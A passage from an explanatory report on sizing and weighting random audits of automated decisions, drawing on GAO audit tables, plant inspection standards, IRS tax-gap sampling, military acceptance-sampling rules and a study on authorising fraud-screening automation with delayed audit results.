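
If a share p of decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An operator who wants a chance C of seeing at least one error needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

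n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p)

For a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, n is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Plant inspectors use the same formula when they check shipments for pests. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists the sample sizes for large shipments. At 95% confidence, inspectors need 59 units to detect an infestation of 5% and 2,995 to detect one of 0.1%. For a shipment of only 2,000 units, they need 277 to detect an infestation of 1%. If inspectors notice the pest in only 80% of the infested units they examine, they need 373 units from a large shipment instead of 299.

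The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. The limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n decisions would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 audited decisions contain no errors, the upper limit is about 1%.

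*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a new policy under which 100 patients came to no harm, though the risk could still be as high as 3%. The paper restricts the rule to samples of at least 30 because the approximation is poor when the risk is high. The limit is one-sided, and some statisticians prefer the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 clean audits.

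### Allowing for a few errors

An audit of 299 decisions is good at detecting a high error rate, but it is too strict if the operator treats any error as a failure. Suppose the operator will accept an error rate of up to 1%. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail 78% of the time because the audit would find at least one error.

US federal auditors deal with this by checking more items and allowing some failures. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and a council of inspectors general, covers tests of financial controls, such as checking whether an authorised person approved each invoice. Passing the test in any row below gives 90% confidence that the control fails no more than 5% of the time. The last column, calculated from the binomial distribution, is the chance that the test rejects a control whose true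 failure rate is only 1%.

| Items checked | Failures allowed | Chance of rejecting a control that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 36% |
| 78 | 1 | 18% |
| 105 | 2 | 9% |
| 132 | 3 | 4% |
| 158 | 4 | 2% |

The auditor has to pick a row of the table before starting. An auditor who checks 45 items, finds one failure and then checks 33 more to qualify for the second row gives the control an extra chance to pass, so the stated confidence no longer holds. GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before adding items and not to use this table to evaluate the enlarged sample. IPPC calls it unacceptable to repeat a correctly applied sampling method in the hope of a different result.

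GAO requires auditors to count an item as a failure if they can't examine it by any method, for example because the file has disappeared. An organisation auditing automated decisions could do the same when it can't reconstruct the system's inputs. Otherwise poor record-keeping would lower its measured error rate.

The confidence level is also a matter of judgement. GAO generally accepts 90% for these tests because auditors also learn about the controls from interviews, observation and other checks. To test whether transactions complied with the law, it suggests 80% confidence and 32 items if the relevant controls work, or 95% confidence and 58 items if they don't (the formula gives 59). An operator with no complaints, appeals or other feedback has a good reason to choose the higher level.

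### Percentages and counts

Many organisations set their audits as a percentage of decisions. The trouble is that precision depends mainly on the number of audits, so the same percentage can be far too little for a small system and far too much for a large one. With an audit rate of 5%:

| Decisions | Audits at 5% | Upper limit on the error rate if no audit finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | about 25% |
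| 2,000 | 100 | about 3% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | about 0.006% |

If an organisation audits ten of 200 decisions and finds no errors, a quarter of the decisions could still be wrong. But few operators need to know an error rate to within a few thousandths of a percent. At ten minutes each, 50,000 audits take more than 8,000 hours, or over a year of full-time work for four people. About 1,520 audits would measure a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, and the organisation could use the rest of the time to look for particular kinds of error.

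IPPC makes the same comparison for inspectors who want to detect a 10% infestation. If they always examine 2% of a shipment, they have a 19% chance of finding the pest in a shipment of 100 units, 88% in one of 1,000 and 99.8% in one of 3,000. A random sample of 25 to 29 units gives them about a 95% chance in all three.

Auditing a percentage of decisions makes sense when the purpose is deterrence. A person who submits a false claim cares about the chance that someone will read it, which is 0.03% if 300 of a million claims are audited. Percentages also suit audits meant to catch and correct errors, since reviewing twice the share of decisions catches about twice as many errors. An operator that wants both measurement and deterrence can set a minimum number of audits for measurement and add a percentage where that number is too small to deter false claims.

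Software that handles cases one at a time needs an audit rate. The operator can calculate it by dividing the number of audits by the expected number of decisions. For 90,000 decisions, 299 audits is a rate of about 0.33%, and 1,520 is about 1.7%. A slightly higher rate protects against doing too few audits in a month with fewer decisions than expected.

### Where 5% and 10% come from

The formulas seldom produce round percentages, which usually come from a rule, a contract, a convention or a budget. The 10% in cervical screening, for example, comes from a federal rule that applies to laboratories of all sizes.

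A contract sets how many decisions physicians review in Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), physicians review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then until the 12-month contract ends, they review 5–10% of decisions each month.

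The first two stages review a fixed number of cases. If physicians found no errors in the first 250, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2%, and if they found none in all 1,250, it would be 0.24%. The last stage reviews 5% of requests, so its upper limit depends on demand. At 400 requests a month, that is 20 reviews, and a month without errors would leave an upper limit of about 14%. At 40,000 requests, it is 2,000 reviews and a limit of 0.15%.

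Doctronic's results so far suggest that a month without disagreements is unlikely. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Measuring a 9% disagreement rate to within three percentage points takes about 350 reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires separate agreement rates for renewals and refusals. Refusals are the smaller group, so their estimate will be less precise unless physicians review a larger share of them.

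The percentage stage had not begun when these results appeared. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that a practitioner still had to authorise every request, and Fierce Healthcare's later article also placed the pilot in its first phase. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A count of disagreements would not show this, because it treats trivial and dangerous ones alike.

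Other round numbers come from convention. GAO auditors generally use a 5% tolerable rate, the highest failure rate they will accept, when they test compliance. They check 32 or 58 transactions, whether the agency made 10,000 payments or 10 million, but the 5% is easy to mistake for the share of transactions to check. The 95% confidence level is also a convention. Software documentation can spread such figures too, since a customer may copy an example, such as AWS's random 5% of high-scoring pay dates, without asking what that sample would detect.

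A budget usually limits the number of audits, however that number is chosen. A manager with 10,000 reviews to allocate may set aside 500 for random audits because 5% seems reasonable. The formulas can then be used in reverse to find how precise the results will be. With 500 audits, the manager could measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.9 points, or rule out a rate above 0.6% if every audited decision is right. If that is too imprecise to act on, the manager can ask for more reviews or combine several months' results.

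### Errors with a shared cause

The detection formula includes one factor of 1 − p for each audit, which is valid only if the audit results are independent. Errors that share a cause can violate this assumption, depending on how the auditor draws the sample.

Suppose the 90,000 unreviewed decisions come from 100 clinics, with 900 from each. The system misreads one clinic's claim form and gets all 900 of that clinic's decisions wrong, but makes no other errors. A random sample of 299 decisions, drawn individually from all 90,000, still has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The chance would be the same if the 900 errors were spread across all the clinics.

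Now suppose files are easier to collect by clinic, so the auditors pick 15 clinics at random and check 20 claims at each. They check 300 claims but have only a 15% chance of picking the faulty clinic. The other 85% of the time, they find nothing wrong, and the rule of three would mislead them into thinking the error rate is probably below 1%. Once they find one correct claim at a clinic, the other 19 add no information, because they must be correct too.

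The design effect measures how much information an audit loses in this way. Let m be the number of decisions checked in each group, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in the same group. It is 0 if one error makes others in the group no more likely, and 1 if each group is either all right or all wrong. The variance of the number of errors found in a group has m terms of p(1 − p), one for each decision, and m(m − 1) terms of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. The total is mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent errors would give only mp(1 − p), so the variance is larger by a factor of:

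design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent audits they are worth. In the clinic example, ρ is 1 and m is 20, so the design effect is 20 and the 300 audits are worth 15 independent ones.

Real correlations are usually weaker, but they can still make an audit substantially less precise. With 20 claims per clinic and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. An audit of 1,520 claims is only as precise as one of about 524 independent claims, and its margin of error grows from 0.5 points to 0.85. Restoring the half-point margin would take about 4,400 claims. Sampling more clinics, with 5 claims from each, lowers the design effect to 1.4 and the total to about 2,130. Even at a ρ of 0.01, checking 100 decisions per group roughly doubles the number of audits needed.

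An operator can estimate ρ from past audits by comparing how much error rates vary between groups with how much they would by chance. Without past audits, the estimate is largely guesswork. IPPC has a correction for pests that cluster within boxes but concedes that inspectors generally don't know the degree of clustering. IPPC suggests dividing the shipment into sections and sampling from every one. Automated decisions stored in a database are normally easy to draw individually, so grouping is a problem mainly where reviewers need paper files or site visits.

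A sample can represent all clinics fairly but include too few claims from each to show much about any one of them. A sample of 300 claims spread evenly over 100 clinics has only about three from each. GAO tells auditors who treat locations as separate populations to draw a separate sample for each. Ruling out a 1% error rate at each of 12 offices therefore takes about 12 × 299 audits, or 3,588, and slightly fewer if the offices are small.

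Errors can also cluster in time. A software update in April may cause hundreds of similar errors, and even a very large audit of March's decisions can't detect them. The upper limit on the error rate from a clean audit applies only to the period sampled. Extending it to later months means assuming that nothing important has changed.

### Audits of whether researchers understand AI-produced work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) applies the detection formula to people's understanding. It is a proposal for AI companies where AI writes most of the new code and staff may approve work they don't understand. Its evidence that people are paying less attention comes from public AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, even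 on changes with no detectable AI use. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, which is a reason to test understanding directly.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors select a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible have to explain at short notice how it works, why they designed it that way and what the results showed. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work, though nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they fail, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

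These audits take skilled people a long time, so the auditors have a fixed budget. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits give a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of finding at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If staff fail to understand 25% of the work, 17 audits a quarter will almost certainly reveal it, which is a modest amount of effort for detecting a serious breakdown. But 17 audits could easily miss smaller problems. At a failure rate of 5%, they would find a failure only 58% of the time. Even if all 17 teams passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 16%.

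The table's figures also hold only if failures are independent. A hurried team that approves AI output unread will probably fail on most of its work, and auditors have a practical reason to return to the same teams because learning each team's systems takes time. If they did about four audits per team and the correlation between failures within a team (ρ) were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5. The 17 audits would then give about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the chance of detecting a 25% failure rate would drop from 99% to roughly 86%.

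For lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some audits on signs of risk, such as a fall in human review, and reporting them separately from audits chosen to cover the organisation. Auditors may cancel a risk-based audit if the written record shows that people understood the work, but they must complete every audit selected at random. Otherwise they could drop the cases they expected to go well, and the failure rate among the rest would be higher than the true rate.

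## Uneven sampling and changing the audit rate over time

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every decision is equally likely to be selected. An operator who knows where errors are likely may audit some kinds of decision more often, or raise the audit rate after a bad month. Either change makes the sample uneven, so the operator has to correct for it when calculating the error rate.

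### Weighting an uneven sample

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 100,000 decisions took effect without review: 90,000 routine ones and 10,000 risky ones, such as payments to new accounts. The auditor samples 1% of the routine decisions and 20% of the risky ones.

| Stratum | Decisions | Audits | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the stratum |
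|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 900 |
| Risky | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 500 |
| Both | 100,000 | 2,900 | 109 | | 1,400 |

The estimated error rate is 1,400 out of 100,000, or 1.4%. Dividing the 109 errors by the 2,900 audits gives 3.8%, which is wrong because risky decisions make up 69% of the audits but only 10% of all decisions. The unweighted figure would also rise if the operator audited more risky decisions next quarter, even if the system had not changed.

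Statisticians usually make this correction by weighting each audited decision by the inverse of its selection probability. A routine decision had a 1% chance of selection, so it stands for 100 decisions, and a risky one had a 20% chance, so it stands for 5. The estimated number of errors is again 9 × 100 + 100 × 5 = 1,400. The method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it works even when every decision has a different selection probability.

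### Dividing audits between strata

The 2,900 audits in the example found many errors but measured the overall rate rather poorly. The routine stratum contains most of the decisions and received less than a third of the audits, so most of the uncertainty comes from there. The best division for measurement is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives stratum h a share of the n audits proportional to its size N_h times its standard deviation S_h:

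n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

For a stratum h with error rate p, S_h is √(p(1 − p)). The stratum adds about N_h²S_h²/n_h to the variance of the estimated number of errors, so one more audit there reduces the variance by about N_h²S_h²/n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving an audit from the second to the first would improve the estimate. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, so n_h is proportional to N_h S_h, as in the formula.

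In the example, S is about 0.099 for routine decisions and 0.218 for risky ones. Neyman allocation therefore puts 2,332 audits in the routine stratum and 568 in the risky one. The table compares this with other ways of using the same 2,900 audits.

| Design | Routine audits | Risky audits | Errors found, on average | 95% margin on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky decisions only | 0 | 2,900 | 145 | No estimate possible |
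| 1% and 20% | 900 | 2,000 | 109 | 0.59 points |
| Neyman allocation | 2,332 | 568 | 52 | 0.41 points |
| Simple random sample | about 2,610 | about 290 | 41 | 0.43 points |

Neyman allocation barely improves on a simple random sample here because the two error rates are not very different. If they were 0.1% and 10%, Neyman allocation would need only about a third as many audits for the same precision. A moderately wrong guess at the error rates reduces precision only slightly and does not bias the result.

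Social media companies use the same idea to estimate how often people see content that breaks the rules. Meta, for example, says that if such content were viewed more often in Facebook's Groups than in its Feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate, partly to narrow the range it reports.

### Why every decision needs some chance of selection

If the operator audited only the risky decisions and weighted them correctly, it would estimate 500 errors and report an overall rate of 0.5%. The estimate would miss the 900 routine errors. Weighting could not recover them, because each weight is the inverse of the selection probability, and zero has no inverse. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) explains that unequal selection probabilities cause no problem if they are known and positive, but that many platforms now send only the highest-scoring items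 to reviewers. Low-scoring items then have little or no chance of selection, and a confident system's errors would be among them.

Very small selection probabilities make the estimated number of errors too erratic to use, even though it is right on average. If the audit picks a decision that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, that decision counts as 10,000, so a single error adds 10,000 to the estimate. In most months the audit would pick no such decision, and the estimate would be too low. Operators therefore set a minimum selection probability.

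*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples posts unevenly every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times the sum of its risk score and a small constant. The constant lets posts with very low scores be picked, and posts without a score receive a typical one. The risk score affects only which posts the company checks, not whether it counts a post as a violation. If the model that produces the scores gets worse, the estimate mostly becomes less precise rather than biased.

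Dobi and colleagues also found that these estimates correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Some people don't report content that they went looking for. An operator that judges its error rate by complaints could similarly miss errors that people don't complain about.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled posts. This cut the cost to less than a tenth of that of a process using only human reviewers, and the time to about a fifteenth. But even a very accurate labeller can badly distort the estimate of a rare event.

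Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model recognises 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. In a million views, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the rest. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true one. If people have measured the model's false positive rate f and its recall r, the share of violations it recognises, they can correct the measured rate m:

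true rate = (m − f) / (r − f)

Here that is (0.0019 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. The human checks that measure f and r must use the same random sampling design as the main sample, because conveniently chosen examples may be easier or harder than what users see. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when false positives reach roughly a tenth of the measured rate. If the figure jumps, experts check the flagged posts that contributed most to it before anyone treats the change as real.

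Prediction-powered inference is a more general method. A model labels every decision, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample corrects the model's overall figure. Suppose a second AI system checks all 90,000 unreviewed decisions from the earlier example and flags 1.2% of them as wrong. People check a random 1,000 and find that the system wrongly flagged three decisions and missed one error. It therefore overcounted by two in 1,000, or 0.2 points, and the corrected error rate is 1%.

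The margin of error now depends on how often the people and the checking model disagree. With four disagreements in 1,000, it is about 0.39 points, compared with 0.62 for the human labels alone. Human labels alone would need nearly 2,500 audits to match that. The result stays valid even if the checking model shares the original system's blind spots, because the human sample corrects for them. But when errors are rare, the checking model has to be very accurate to help. If it disagreed with people on 14 cases in 1,000, the margin would be about 0.73 points, and the operator would do better to use the human labels alone.

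People can also review more of the cases where a model is least sure. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) make uncertain cases more likely to be selected, weight the human corrections to account for this, and use the model's own labels for the rest. On data from opinion research, a census and protein science, this method needed far fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy as methods that fix the sample in advance.

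Auditing uncertain decisions more often depends on having accurate uncertainty scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can make the estimates very noisy, because some selection probabilities become extreme. The worst case is a confidently wrong answer, which has a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight if picked. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) limits this problem by mixing targeted and uniform sampling. With 1,000 audits for 90,000 decisions, reserving a fifth of the audits for uniform sampling gives every decision at least a 0.22% chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 450.

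### Tax audits that find money and tax audits that measure

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns to recover unpaid tax, so it targets people who probably owe a lot. It also needs to audit a sample of all taxpayers to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay.

The IRS has traditionally kept targeted and random audits separate. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between academics and IRS staff, explains that operational audits examine particular issues on returns with high risk scores. The National Research Program (NRP) audits a stratified random sample and checks each return almost line by line. The IRS used only NRP audits to estimate how much income individuals misreport. It also trained its risk-scoring model on them, so the targeted audits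 depended on the random ones.

Random audits are expensive, and they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. According to GAO's June 2024 report *Tax Gap*, the first NRP sample, for tax year 2001, had about 45,000 returns. Annual samples had 12,500 to 14,200 returns from 2007 to 2014 and only 3,400 in 2016, a cut the IRS attributed to declining resources.

The IRS then redesigned the program around AI models that predict how likely a return is to be wrong and by how much. For tax year 2021, it drew two samples. The first had 1,500 returns, and every return in the country had a chance of selection. The IRS used the models to form subgroups within this sample that might reveal new kinds of error. The second had 2,500 returns that the models predicted would produce large tax changes. Only the first sample can support an estimate for all taxpayers by itself.

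IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall estimate less certain. Estimates for particular groups lose more certainty. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. The IRS was looking for ways to add data from operational audits. GAO criticised the agency for dropping the old method after tax year 2019 without a plan for evaluating the new one.

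The largest uncertainty comes from the examiners, and better sampling would not remove it. GAO reports that when the IRS adjusts for what its examiners miss, its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary NRP examiners looked at the same returns and generally identified different problems.

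Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated NRP audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and had several methods choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, with the results provided a year later. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, predicts how much each return understates the tax owed and groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then picks bins at random, favouring high-risk ones, and draws a random return from each chosen bin. Because the selection probabilities are known, weighting each audited return by the inverse of its probability gives an unbiased estimate. One setting controls how strongly the method favours high-risk bins, and another guarantees each bin a minimum chance of being picked.

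| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
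| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The bias is the estimate's average error over 20 runs, and the spread is its standard deviation between runs. The steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection, but its estimate varied about 1.7 times as much. The differences in revenue among the four targeted methods could be due to chance.

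Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, and US budget guidance from 2018 required statistically valid ones. Yet in any one year, an unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one. Combining bias and spread, the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling typically missed by about 25%. The second method in the table, which used a model to estimate the average for the whole population, including unaudited returns, typically missed by about 10%. A company that wants a rough internal figure might reasonably prefer the second method. For an official statistic, its bias is a problem because it does not average out over the years, and nobody can tell how large it is without a separate random sample.

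### Rules for tightening and relaxing inspection

Manufacturers have long had formal rules for changing how strictly they inspect. In acceptance sampling, they test a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, traces the method to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. The army could not test every bullet because testing a bullet destroys it, but testing none would have risked failures in battle.

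The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out three levels of inspection. Every product starts at the normal level, and the level changes depending on the product's record.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten batches in a row pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
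| Reduced to normal | A batch fails or is borderline, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a halt | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

After a halt, inspection resumes at the tightened level, and only once the manufacturer has corrected the problem. The rules deliberately make inspection harder to relax than to tighten, requiring ten passes to relax it below normal but only two failures to tighten it.

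Tightening inspection usually means allowing fewer defects rather than testing more items. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a target of at most 1% defective, normal inspection tests 125 items and allows three defects. Tightened inspection tests the same number and allows two. Reduced inspection tests 50. If 3% of a batch is defective, it has a 48% chance of passing normal inspection and a 27% chance of passing tightened inspection. A single bad batch can easily pass, so the protection comes from applying the rules to a long series of batches.

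The military later withdrew its standard, but standards derived from it are still in use (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*). ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international version, also covers records and administrative procedures. It adds skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors leave out some batches entirely. The final draft of the ISO standard allows this only for producers with good quality controls whose previous ten batches met the criteria. Inspectors then check two randomly chosen batches in every five.

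An operator could treat each week's automated decisions as a batch. It would tighten auditing after two failed weeks out of five. After five failures under tightened auditing, it would suspend automation until someone had found the cause. A software update would count as irregular production, so a system on reduced auditing would return to the normal level. Auditing fewer decisions every week is safer than skipping whole weeks, because a fault could begin and end in a week that nobody checked.

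Operators also have a reason to depart from the manufacturing rules and audit more decisions after a failure, because they need to find out what went wrong. The audit rate then varies over time, so the results need weighting. Suppose a system makes 90,000 decisions a month. The operator audits 1% of them in March and finds 9 errors in 900 audits, then audits 10% in April and finds 270 errors in 9,000 audits. Pooling the audits gives an error rate of 2.8%. Weighting each month's error rate by its number of decisions gives 2%, based on an estimated 900 errors in March and 2,700 in April.

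### When audit evidence goes out of date

Switching rules rely on recent batches being a good guide to the next one. This may not hold in fraud control, where criminals change their methods and a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, August 2026) proposes a way to decide how much a firm may automate when its audit results are always somewhat old.

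A fixed model gives each transaction a fraud score. The firm automatically approves transactions with scores at or below a lower threshold and blocks those at or above an upper threshold, and it sends the rest to analysts. It also sets a risk limit for each automatic action. For example, at most 2% of approved transactions may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of blocked transactions may be legitimate. Every transaction has the same known chance of a random audit, and each audit result arrives after a delay.

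A region of scores qualifies for automation only if it passes this test:

upper limit on the error rate from past audits + L × average age of those audits ≤ risk limit

L is an allowance for how much the error rate could have risen per day or other period since the audits. The firm must choose it before looking at the audit errors. For each action, the method tests up to 40 thresholds, using a stricter confidence level to account for the number tested, and automates the largest region that passes. Everything else stays with the analysts. Using audits from a longer period reduces statistical uncertainty but raises their average age, so the best period balances the two.

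On one day in the study, the firm had 6,643 audit results for payments scored at or below 0.0373, with 85 errors and an average age of about 15 days. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906% with no allowance for change over time. That was below the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, for 798 reviews in all. Fraud turned out to be 1.48% of the approved payments. But an allowance of only 0.01 percentage points per day of average age would have added 0.15 points to the upper bound and raised it above 2%.

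#### The data and the main results

Deng used three public datasets in chronological order, training the model on the earliest transactions, setting the candidate thresholds on the next period, and testing on the last.

| Dataset | Transactions in the test | Fraudulent | Length of one period | Limit on fraud among approvals | Automated | Total human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 334,125 | 12,249 | A day | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
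| ULB-Worldline (European cards) | 140,021 | 211 | An hour | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ (cryptocurrency) | 13,123 | 828 | A time step | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

These results assume no change since the audits (L = 0), a delay of three periods, and audit rates of 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. The automation and review rates add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some automated decisions. Average fraud among approvals stayed below the limit in all three datasets. Only the cryptocurrency data supported automatic blocking.

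Simpler rules often required less human review. One that used the same recent audits but ignored their age required 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less, depending on the dataset.

#### Why more auditing can mean less work

In a separate comparison on the online payments, Deng varied the audit rate with a three-day delay. Total review is the share of payments sent to analysts because automation is not authorised, plus the audits of automated payments. The last two columns are calculated from the totals, assuming audits are spread evenly.

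| Audit rate | Total human review | Payments not automated | Audits of automated payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

Auditing 5% of payments provides too little evidence to authorise much automation. Doubling the rate to 10% adds 4.7 points of auditing but removes 8.5 points of ordinary review. Doubling it again adds 9.1 points and removes only 2.8, because most of the payments that can qualify for automation already do. The 10% rate therefore gives the lowest workload of the four. The best rate differs between datasets. With no delay, it was 20% for both the card and the cryptocurrency data.

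Auditing is less worthwhile when results are delayed, because the firm pays for each audit now and gets the evidence later. On the card data, with a 10% audit rate, the share of cases in which the evidence supported automation fell from 25.4% with no delay to 12.1% with a three-hour delay and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay. On the cryptocurrency data, with a 20% audit rate, a delay of seven periods cut automation from 75.3% to 42.4%. Real disputes can take far longer than seven hours, so a firm with a limit as strict as 0.1% would need investigators to settle audited cases quickly.

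#### Why old results cannot prove current safety

Deng proves that no amount of past evidence can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how conditions change over time. Two worlds can have identical histories, scores and audit results even though none of the payments approved today is fraudulent in one and all of them are in the other. A rule that uses only the available data makes the same decision in both worlds, so it can't guarantee a low error rate in both.

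The allowance L is that missing assumption. If L is large enough and the audits are properly random, the method keeps the chance of ever authorising a region that breaks its limit below a preset level. But L can't be determined from the data. Deng tried to estimate it from the earlier part of each dataset and found the audits too sparse to give a useful value.

For the online payments, an allowance of 1% of the risk limit per day cut automation from 84.4% to 53.0%, and 2.5% per day cut it to 5.4%. In simulations where the true error rate was just above the limit, an allowance half the correct size led to wrong authorisations up to 61% of the time, compared with about 4% for the correct allowance. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated wrong authorisations, but safe regions then passed only 1.2% of the time, down from 29.5%.

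#### The failed stress test

A fourth dataset, BAF, contains a million synthetic bank account applications, grouped by month. Before looking at its records, Deng wrote down a prediction that automation would fall to zero in all ten runs when the allowance rose to 10% of the risk limit per month, as it had in the other datasets at 10% per period. The prediction failed in every run, with 99.2% of applications still automated.

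The age of the evidence explains this. The BAF audits were one month old, so an allowance of 10% per month used up only a tenth of the risk limit, and the audit results left more than enough room for that. For the online payments, the evidence was about 15 days old, so 10% per day would use up one and a half times the limit. A firm therefore can't just copy another firm's allowance, because it has to consider how old its own evidence is and how much room its audits leave.

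#### Limits of simulated audits

This study simulated its audits. After an artificial delay, Deng's software revealed the answers already in the datasets for randomly chosen transactions. The card data cover only two days, and the cryptocurrency results leave out every transaction whose true status is unknown. The three main datasets had also informed earlier stages of the research, so they are not a fresh test.

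On the card data, total review averaged 46%, but in the worst 5% of hours analysts had to review everything. The results also depended heavily on which transactions the audit happened to pick, with automation ranging from about 33% to 96% between runs. The risk limit is based on the number of payments, not their value, and fraud's share of approved card payments was about three times as high by value as by number.

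The simulated audits were also always right. If real analysts recognised only 80% of fraudulent payments, a true fraud rate of 2.4% would look like 1.9%, and the method could authorise a region that exceeded its 2% limit.

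## Categories that always go to a person

An organisation may have people review all or nearly all decisions in a sensitive class, whatever their confidence scores. Auditing risky decisions more often than routine ones still leaves most of the risky ones unreviewed.

### Four kinds of sensitive class

| What defines the class | Examples | How software recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject of the case | Self-harm, child abuse, threats of violence | A detector infers it from text or images |
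| The person affected | Children, patients at higher risk | A record such as a date of birth, or an estimate if there is none |
| The data used | Health, ethnicity | The list of fields the system reads |
| The system's output | A rare diagnosis, an accusation of fraud | The output itself |

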